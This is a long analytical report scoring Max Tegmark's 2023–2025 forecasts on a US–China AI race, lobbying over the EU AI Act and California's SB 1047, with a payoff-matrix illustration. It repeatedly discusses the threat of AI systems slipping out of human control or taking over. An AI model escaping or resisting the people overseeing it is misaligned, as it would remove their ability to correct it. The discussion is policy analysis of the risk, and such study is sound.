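# Max Tegmark's predictions on the AI race, industry lobbying and regulation, 2023–2025, checked against events

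## Who Max Tegmark is and what he claimed

Max Tegmark is a Swedish American physicist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce the risk of large-scale catastrophe from powerful technologies. From 2023 to 2025 he argued, in essays, interviews and a submission to the US Senate, that a race between the United States and China to build AI smarter than people would ruin both countries. He thought each government had its own reasons to prevent this, but that industry lobbyists were obstructing the laws needed to do so. By December 2026, many of these claims could be checked against what governments and companies had and hadn't done.

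The Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page lists him as founder and chair, though between 2023 and 2025 he appeared publicly as its president. His recent safety research focuses on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He also wrote the bestseller *Life 3.0*, about being human in an age of AI.

FLI funds research, grades AI companies on safety, and publishes and campaigns for policy proposals. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) describes it as an organization that campaigns against the dangers of AI. It has more than 35 staff, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Tegmark says that lobbyists weaken AI laws, but he helps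 lead an organization that lobbies for stronger ones, so he is a party to the disputes he comments on. His arguments should still be considered, but FLI's accounts of its own polls and campaigns need extra scrutiny.

### The terms

Tegmark's October 2024 essay against racing China, *The Hopium Wars*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, a definition he credits to the AI researcher Shane Legg. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) used a looser definition that required only "most intellectual tasks", including AI development. A system could meet the 2023 definition but not the 2024 one, so whether AGI has arrived may depend on which is used.

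Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark expects it to follow AGI quickly, relying on an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that is better than people at such work can design a better machine, which can then design a better one, with fewer people needed each round. Tegmark thinks this could cut the time it takes technology to double in power from years to weeks or hours.

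In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted to a series of Senate meetings on AI, Tegmark (2023) sorts AI systems into three categories: narrow, controllable general-purpose, and uncontrollable. He puts superintelligence in the third by definition, but people disagree about whether anyone could ever control such a system, and a definition can't settle that. Elsewhere he leaves the question open. His April 2023 essay grants that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits if its goals matched ours.

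Tegmark calls the alternative "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He includes self-driving cars, medical research systems and even today's military AI. Because the definition depends on control, AGI would also become tool AI if somebody learned how to control it. A year later he based the distinction on a system's design instead. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an account of his 2025 talk in Lisbon, lists three "superpowers" (intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy) and describes controllable tools as having one or two of them.

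Binding safety standards are legal requirements that a product must meet before a company may sell it or, for the most dangerous technologies, build it. Tegmark's models are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, and its counterpart for aircraft, both of which expect companies to quantify safety. *The Hopium Wars* puts the tolerated failure rate of a jet engine below 0.0001% per hour and calls for a similar quantitative guarantee from AGI developers. Tegmark also holds that nobody yet knows how to control AGI. His standards would therefore have much the same effect as a pause, halting AGI until someone learned how to control it, just as a drug cannot be sold until its maker has shown that it works.

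### Two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power and liability for harm.

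The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the requested pause did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

Elon Musk, then an adviser to FLI, signed the letter, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari, according to TIME's September 2023 interview *Max Tegmark*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures by September 2023 and 31,810 in 2026, so nearly all of them came in the first six months.

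No pause followed the letter. A month later, Tegmark noted that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had agreed to one, and added, "No player can pause alone." In September, he said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause but had wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. He cited the Senate hearings that followed as a sign of success.

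This is a convenient thing to say afterwards, and it fits poorly with a letter that told labs to stop "immediately". But his April essay discussed at length the commercial and geopolitical pressures that kept the labs going. It did not predict that they would comply, so the letter is better read as a failed demand than as a failed forecast.

The second letter, published on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the first letter, it sets no six-month limit. Its signatories disagreed about whether it called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said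 it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to requiring adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings, partly because it does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or measure the buy-in.

The signatories were a much odder mix this time. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. The press release by Hardin, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, adds Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and several religious leaders. AFP counted more than 700 names on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 and called the group the broadest ever to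 sign an open letter on AI safety. By 2026 the total was 134,015, about four times that of the pause letter. No government had enacted the prohibition by December 2026.

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. In it, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark, FLI's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone outside the 5%. But a person can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first under sensible rules. The 64% figure better measures support for what the statement asked.

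### The main claims

Tegmark's colleagues often say similar things. In its 2024 *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, for instance, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were racing without meaningful guardrails. The claims below are ones Tegmark made in his own name.

- In April 2023 he wrote that the race to superintelligence is "probably a suicide race", which no country can win because nobody would control the result.
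- In the same essay he wrote that the AI industry had shown itself unable to regulate itself, so that its voluntary restraint could not be relied on.
- In September 2023 he said that tech lobbyists exaggerate the Chinese threat to derail regulation, and that safety standards will come if politicians listen to voters instead.
- In November 2024 he predicted that the US and Chinese governments would each impose safety standards and then press other countries to join a moratorium on AGI, as Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* reports.

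### Which claims events can test

Tegmark makes four kinds of claim, and treating them all as predictions would make his record look better than it is in some places and worse in others.

Tegmark's essays and interviews from these years contain no clear forecast that something would happen by a certain date. Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation* (2024) reports the nearest example, from a panel at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon that November. Tegmark hoped that Musk would persuade Trump that it was against American interests for companies to "build something that we lose control over in two years". He mentioned the two years only in passing, while describing what Trump ought to understand, so it would be harsh to hold him to them. Read as a forecast, the remark came due in November 2026 and failed, since humanity had not lost control to machines in the sense he meant.

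Tegmark mostly relied on other people's forecasts for AI timelines. In September 2023 he told Albergotti that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, and cited a forecast on Metaculus that superintelligence would follow within a year. Asked whether he believed it would happen so fast, he said he didn't know when things would happen, but that it was "quite likely that we're very close". A year later *The Hopium Wars* called the exact date irrelevant to its argument, which depends only on AGI arriving before anyone can control it.

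The same essay makes a strong conditional forecast, a prediction that one thing will happen if another does. Under the "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain a lead over its rivals. The essay claims that if the West follows this strategy, it "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. Such firm wording makes the forecast hard to defend if the West adopts the strategy and these results don't follow. If the West never adopts it, the forecast can't be counted as right or wrong. The forecast is harder to judge if governments adopt only part of the strategy, because people can then dispute whether the condition was met.

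Much of what sounds like prediction in Tegmark's writing describes something already under way. In a typical example from April 2023, he listed four precautions that earlier thinkers had recommended for powerful AI: not teaching it to code, not connecting it to the internet, not giving outside programmers open access to it, and not starting an arms race. He wrote that companies had broken all four. One can dispute whether the industry had ever accepted these as rules, but the evidence already existed when he wrote, so if he was right, it would show good observation rather than foresight.

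Tegmark made five recommendations in his statement to the Senate forum. He proposed requiring independent audits and a license before highly capable general-purpose systems could be deployed, with the burden of proof on the developer. He also recommended mandatory cybersecurity standards with registration of large computing purchases and training runs, a central federal regulator, legal liability for harm, and more public money for safety research. Because these are proposals rather than predictions, later events cannot prove them false.

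So only the two kinds of forecast can be scored as predictions, because only they are claims about the future that could turn out false. Even these are hard to prove wrong if they have no date. In the week of the Lisbon conference, for example, Tegmark told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that he was "quite optimistic" about getting safety standards globally. If those standards don't exist two years later, he can fairly answer that he gave no date.

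The missing probability also makes the prediction hard to grade, because "quite optimistic" could mean 90% or 55%. Forecasters often grade a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. If the event never happened, a 90% forecast would score 0.81, which is very poor, while a 55% forecast would score about 0.30, a little worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

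Tegmark is both a forecaster and a campaigner, which also makes his predictions harder to identify. On stage in Lisbon, he said he thought national standards in both countries "will happen". That same week, he described them to Davies as "My vision for success". The first is a forecast and the second is closer to a recommendation, and he may not have drawn the distinction himself.

An undated forecast can still be tested less strictly, by checking whether the predicted event had happened by December 2026 and, if not, whether governments were moving toward it or away from it. Tegmark has applied something like this test to himself. In September 2023, TIME asked him how the moment differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier. He answered that AI's power had grown faster than he expected and regulation more slowly. He was admitting two errors, though both make his warnings look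 more urgent, and nobody can say how large they were without the original numbers.

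## The US–China race: was it avoidable, and did governments step in?

In April 2023 Tegmark called the pursuit of superintelligence "probably a suicide race". By October 2024, in *The Hopium Wars*, he had dropped the "probably" and extended the claim to AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence. He defined a suicide race as one in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser.

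### How the argument works

Tegmark's argument started from the claim that AGI would probably arrive before anyone could control it, because forecasts for AGI had shrunk from decades to years while research on control had lagged. He wrote that companies mostly train language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids was too primitive to count as a coherent field. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

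Next, he argued that racing makes matters worse because both sides will cut corners on safety to finish first. An AGI that nobody controls would then be no more useful to the country that built it than to its rival.

The point about cutting corners matters only if controlling AGI is possible but takes time to work out. If control is impossible, the builder fails however careful they are. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about timing. That claim is Tegmark's judgment about a research field he works in, and he put it fairly carefully in October 2024, calling a solution in time "highly unlikely".

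He was less careful a month later, after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. He wrote that leading experts agree there is no way to control such a system, and cited a 2023 warning about human extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The warning is good evidence that the risk is serious, but poor evidence of a consensus that control will fail. A person can think AI might cause extinction and still expect to keep control of it, and those three executives went on trying to build AGI.

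### The case for racing

In October 2024, Tegmark mainly criticized Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had set out the entente strategy. In the passage Tegmark quotes, Amodei proposes that democracies secure their own chip supply, scale up AI quickly and block or delay their rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually do better by taking the same deal than by fighting.

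This strategy is attractive because it doesn't depend on trusting China's promises and gives China something to gain by stopping. If China would build AGI whatever the United States did, American restraint would only change who got there first. An authoritarian government with an AGI it could control might be impossible to remove. A comfortable lead might also give the leading country time to be careful.

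All of this requires the winner to keep control of its AI. Tegmark says that Amodei and other supporters of the strategy accept that machines could take over and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control".

### An illustration with numbers

A two-player game with invented payoffs illustrates how much depends on that prediction. The United States and China each choose to race or hold back, and *p* is the chance that whoever builds AGI keeps control of it. A country scores +10 if it wins and keeps control, −5 if its rival does, and +3 if both hold back. If the winner loses control of its AGI, both countries score −100. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

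If both sides race, each side's expected payoff is *p* × (½ × 10 − ½ × 5) − 100 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 102.5*p* − 100. Racing alone gives 110*p* − 100, and holding back while the rival races gives 95*p* − 100. At *p* = 0.5, one side's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | +3 | −52.5 |
| **Race** | −45 | −48.75 |

Each side should hold back if the other does and race if the other races. Mutual restraint is therefore stable once both sides believe in it, so a race is avoidable, but only with enough trust or some means of verification. The trust needed depends on *p*. At 0.5, racing gains so little and risks so much that a side does better to hold back if it sees more than about a 7% chance that its rival will too. At 0.9, it needs to see about a 63% chance. Above roughly 0.94, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does,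 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Only an agreement with penalties would help then, because trust no longer changes either side's best choice.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about *p*, the chance of keeping control. Tegmark calls this "highly unlikely", which implies a *p* near zero. A commenter under his essay, writing as Noosphere89, says Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–25%. If catastrophe means losing control, *p* is between 0.75 and 0.95. With these payoffs, a 22% chance that the rival will show restraint is enough to justify restraint at 0.75, but at 0.95 even certainty that the rival will hold back isn't enough.

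The example assumes that *p* is the same whether one side races or both do, so it ignores the possibility that competitors cut corners. If a lone builder instead has a 50% chance of keeping control and two hurried builders have only 40%, racing against a rival that also races gives −59, which is worse than the −52.5 for holding back. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as Tegmark's claim that each country would abstain from AGI without any agreement requires. But a country racing alone may not know that it is alone, and may hurry anyway.

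### Objections and replies

Noosphere89, a reader of *The Hopium Wars*, suggested that supporters of the entente fear permanent authoritarian rule more than they fear loss of control. Tegmark replied that even someone with that fear would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that the US and China would instead build increasingly powerful tools they could control, and that mutually assured destruction would keep either from trying to conquer the other.

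This won't persuade anyone who already thinks control is likely. It also depends on no tool being powerful enough to upset the nuclear balance. But fear of authoritarian rule doesn't justify racing by itself. If losing to a rival means a loss of 80 in the example instead of 5, the threshold stays at 0.94, while the trust needed at *p* = 0.5 rises from 7% to 32%, so restraint becomes more fragile but can still be the better choice.

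Other commenters found "tool AI" too vague. One wrote that most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, yet Tegmark's definition would include an AI agent acting on its own as long as somebody could control it. To this commenter, the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without the details. Tegmark answered that the definition was deliberate, and that his safety standards would exclude any system whose maker couldn't show it was controllable. Another commenter pointed out that a perfectly controllable assistant could help someone build an uncontrollable AGI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted assistants.

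These answers move the difficulty from the definition to the standard, which nobody had yet written. A government could seem to confirm his forecast by adopting AI safety standards that do nothing about AGI. One commenter described a worse case, in which a government regulates consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its military.

A commenter, Akash, asked whether any evidence about China would lead Tegmark to support the entente. Tegmark named none. He replied that each government would prevent uncontrollable AGI out of self-interest, and that this hadn't happened yet because a well-funded disinformation campaign had kept leaders from understanding the payoffs. This theory is hard to test because it explains regulation by self-interest and any lack of regulation by disinformation.

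### The Lisbon forecast

Tegmark made a more specific forecast in Lisbon in November 2024, Web Summit reports. First, the United States and China would each adopt national safety standards, "just like they did for medicines and airplanes". Then they would talk to each other about how to keep countries such as North Korea from building AGI. Finally, they would push the rest of the world to sign a treaty imposing a moratorium on building AGI until someone had solved the control problem.

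He expected governments to take the first step out of self-interest. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* quotes him as saying that no government, "including the Chinese government", has an incentive to build something that takes away its power. He also had precedents in the bans on human cloning and bioweapons, and in drug and aircraft regulation, where national regulators set their own rules first and consulted foreign colleagues later, partly because matching rules made exporting easier.

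He was less sure about the United States. He told Davies that much would depend on whether Trump listened to Elon Musk, who had supported a proposed AI safety bill in California, or to opponents of regulation.

### American policy: race first, then talk

In 2025 the opponents of regulation won. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January. Tegmark had predicted that revoking it would matter little because the order was "quite weak regulation". In July the White House published an action plan, *Winning the Race*. Its call to export American AI to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly against rivals is close to the entente strategy.

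The policy continued in 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a November pact among members of Pax Silica, a US-led technology group, to protect critical supply chains amid competition with China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers.

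These measures go a long way toward creating the Western entente that, in Tegmark's other forecast, "virtually guarantees" a Chinese race, but they fall short of a full blockade. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips. China might do that because it is racing to AGI, or simply because it fears losing its chip supply.

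Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first session during trade negotiations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. During the visit, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

The agreement lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged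 that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. This is the closest the talks come to Tegmark's picture of regulators comparing notes.

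Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this commitment. It reports that Xi appealed more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. According to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), by the aggregator BigGo Finance, Trump also told NBC that both countries favored minimum guardrails but had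 not discussed what these would be.

The military understanding fits Tegmark's premise that governments don't want to hand their power to machines. But the understanding concerns how armies use AI and wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

### Do Chinese leaders want to race?

Tegmark thought the race was avoidable. In a comment under his October 2024 essay, he wrote that China's leadership seemed more concerned than Western leaders about the risk of extinction from AI. The user Noosphere89 called the evidence for this fairly weak.

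More evidence is now available, most of it public statements such as Xi's appeal in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the supply-chain declaration by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

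On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency also said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. China already had binding rules for public chatbots when Tegmark spoke in Lisbon, but they deal largely with content, whereas he was predicting measures aimed at loss of control.

This evidence shows that Chinese officials take the problem of controlling AI seriously, at least in public, but not that they would give up AGI if they could build it. China also gives up little by calling for restraint while it trails in chips, since rules that slow the leader help whoever is behind. The domestic plans are better evidence because standards would bind China's own companies, but how much better depends largely on whether the standards cover the development of the most capable systems or only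 the products sold to the public.

### Scoring the forecast

The first step had not happened by December 2026. The United States had no binding national standard for companies to meet before building AGI, and the White House Accord that AI companies signed that September was voluntary. China was moving in the direction Tegmark predicted but had announced plans rather than finished standards, so he deserves partial credit for that prediction.

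Tegmark was less accurate about motives than about events. He expected leaders to regulate AI to keep their power. In September 2026, The Straits Times reports, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump was acting on national self-interest, as Tegmark had said leaders would, but he saw it as a reason not to regulate.

The second step, talks, happened within two years. That counts in Tegmark's favor, since in late 2024 it was far from obvious that a Trump administration would set up a standing dialogue on AI with China. But the talks came before any binding American standard, reversing the order that was central to his theory. He had told a commenter that it was a mistake to think either country would abstain from AGI only because of an agreement between them. Talks might come first partly because, as in the payoff example, countries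 that each fear the other will race need reassurance before they can safely hold back. The September agreement offers little reassurance, because a channel for reporting incidents doesn't let either side check what the other is building.

The third step looks further away than it did in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. China's preference for the United Nations leaves more room for a treaty, but it is not a proposal for a moratorium.

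Delay may also make such a treaty harder to enforce. A commenter on Tegmark's essay argued that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would bring AGI within reach of small data centers, and later of home computers, within about ten years. Governments would then have to police ever smaller machines. Tegmark's plan for the two powers to pressure everyone else to comply is easiest to carry out while building AGI still takes huge data centers, which are hard to hide.

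## Lobbying against binding rules: the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

Tegmark mostly blamed lobbyists for the lack of binding rules on AI. Two legislative fights help test that claim. In 2023 the European Union argued over whether its AI Act should regulate models such as GPT-4 or only the products built on them. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

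### What Tegmark said beforehand

On 27 April 2023, Tegmark took questions about European AI policy from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In the transcript, *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?*, he calls the claim that regulation always harms innovation "a cheap talking point" and accuses lobbyists of citing China to end any discussion of rules.

Tegmark thought good rules would help the industry. Carmakers fought seat belts, he said, yet car sales rose after governments required them, because fewer people died and driving came to seem safe. No carmaker could have achieved that alone. His example also suggests that companies resist rules because the whole industry shares the benefit, while each developer pays for its own testing.

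Tegmark said that day that he expected the AI Act to cover foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. He said regulation "absolutely will happen" in the United States too, probably after Europe set an example, though perhaps too late to keep up with the technology. He also saw less "regulatory capture" in Europe, where he thought companies had less power to steer the rules meant to restrain them. He had spoken with the heads of the leading labs and was "quite confident" that working out rules with them would be "much less adversarial than many people think".

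That last forecast failed within seven months. Tegmark knew the lobbyists' arguments, but he underestimated how hard companies would fight. The Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* recounts his comparison of AI lobbying to the tobacco industry's. He made it in May 2024, after the European fight was over, so it doesn't count as a prediction of that fight.

### Europe's dispute over foundation models

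The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament decided to add some. FLI had pushed for this. Tegmark told his Berlin audience that the institute had "worked quite hard" on it and that he had given a speech at the Parliament against exempting such models.

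Parliament wanted developers to test for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts. By autumn 2023 it was negotiating a tiered version of these rules with Spain, which then chaired the talks among member states. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), this version would also have required developers of "high-impact" models to try to break their own safeguards before release and accept outside audits afterwards.

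France, Germany and Italy rejected this approach, and talks stalled on 10 November. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and binding rules only for risky applications. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law could then have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

Arthur Mensch, head of the French startup Mistral AI, defended this position in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. He argued that governments ban malware but not the programming language C, which people can use to write it. He added that a foundation model is even further removed from any particular use, so regulators should judge what people do with it. Mistral's allies also worried about falling behind, and an open letter from 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness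 and "technological sovereignty".

The Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), which doesn't carry Tegmark's name. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, which makes the models products. Only the developer controls the training data and the model's basic design, so a small company building an application can't repair every flaw it inherits. This is a good reply to Mensch, because a programming language doesn't supply instructions for making a pathogen, but it doesn't settle how many duties a developer should have.

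European businesses were divided over rules for foundation models. An opinion piece in Time noted that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, wanted such rules because the burden would otherwise fall on the smaller firms that used the models.

Tegmark publicly joined the dispute on 26 November, when he argued on X with Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who led its lobbying and had been France's digital minister until 2022. Tegmark said former officeholders should not engage in politics "related to their former portfolio". As minister, O had said "we need more regulation" of AI. O's reversal makes his motives look suspect, but it is irrelevant to whether Mensch was right about models and uses.

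### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The final Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models".

| | Parliament and Spain | France, Germany and Italy | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Risk testing with independent experts | Codes of conduct | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
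| Most powerful models | Safeguard testing before release, outside audits after it | No additional duties | Above 10²⁵ training operations: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act is much weaker than Parliament wanted, but stricter than the three countries' proposal or the Commission's 2021 draft. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, says negotiators removed most of the binding duties Parliament had sought, including checks on fundamental rights. It notes that only GPT-4 met the higher threshold at the time, though many later models passed it. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us". Tegmark correctly forecast that the Act would cover foundation models, but the duties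 were lighter than in the draft he had welcomed.

### Did lobbying change the Act?

Industry had access to EU officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 as meetings with corporate interests. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* had put the figure at 86% partway through that year. Corporate Europe Observatory also found in 2021 that technology companies were spending over €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions on all issues, not only AI. These figures don't measure influence, because officials writing rules for an industry would meet its companies even if they meant to ignore their advice.

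The evidence about particular companies is stronger. Aleph Alpha, a German AI startup, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications but not models, and Germany adopted that position. In France, Stanislas Polu, founder of the startup Dust, attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. He wrote afterwards that the following week the state had made an announcement based on his remarks.

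The French and German governments also wanted a national AI champion, so they may have needed little persuading. A government with that aim will naturally ask its leading AI company what it needs, which makes lobbying hard to separate from industrial policy here. The meetings probably shaped both governments' positions, but nobody knows what they would have done without the meetings.

The large American companies seem to have mattered less at the end. Their chief executives toured European capitals in 2023, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, accuses OpenAI of working to dilute the Act while Sam Altman publicly favored regulation. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, European startups were decisive, and American lobbying waned as Mistral did the "dirty work". Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral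 in February 2024, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Tegmark had expected less regulatory capture in Europe, but the decisive pressure came from European companies lobbying their own governments.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports another explanation for the Act's flaws. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter, blames the "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT appeared, a week before member states were due to finish their own draft. The article also cites FLI's pause letter as part of the alarm at the time. Hasty drafting gave governments an honest reason to resist the new rules. FLI's lobbying had helped put those rules into the bill, so lobbying moved the text in both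 directions.

### Europe after the Act passed

The Act left the details of its rules for AI models to a code of practice. Meyer (2025) reported that in March 2025 lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) called the industry's appeal to innovation a "red herring" and argued that red tape across the single market held back European startups more than AI safeguards did.

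The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties in some other way. The three countries had proposed replacing those duties with codes.

The model rules took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers for violations in August 2026. In November 2025, in a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing duties on high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It said the necessary technical standards weren't ready. These were the longest delays it proposed, even though industry had argued in 2023 that Europe should regulate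 uses instead of models.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which aimed to prevent extreme harms from AI, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, by any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Developers would have to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

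Tegmark supported SB 1047, which contained two of his recommendations to the US Senate, independent audits and liability, but no licensing requirement. He compared the bill to the FDA's requirement for clinical trials. That comparison makes it sound stricter than it was, because developers would have judged the safety of their own models and been held accountable afterward.

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Fortune (2024) reported that by July the bill had set AI safety experts against prominent venture capitalists, and that Wiener had published a letter rebutting what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory" statements about it. KQED reported that Google and Meta complained the testing requirements would discourage developers from sharing code.

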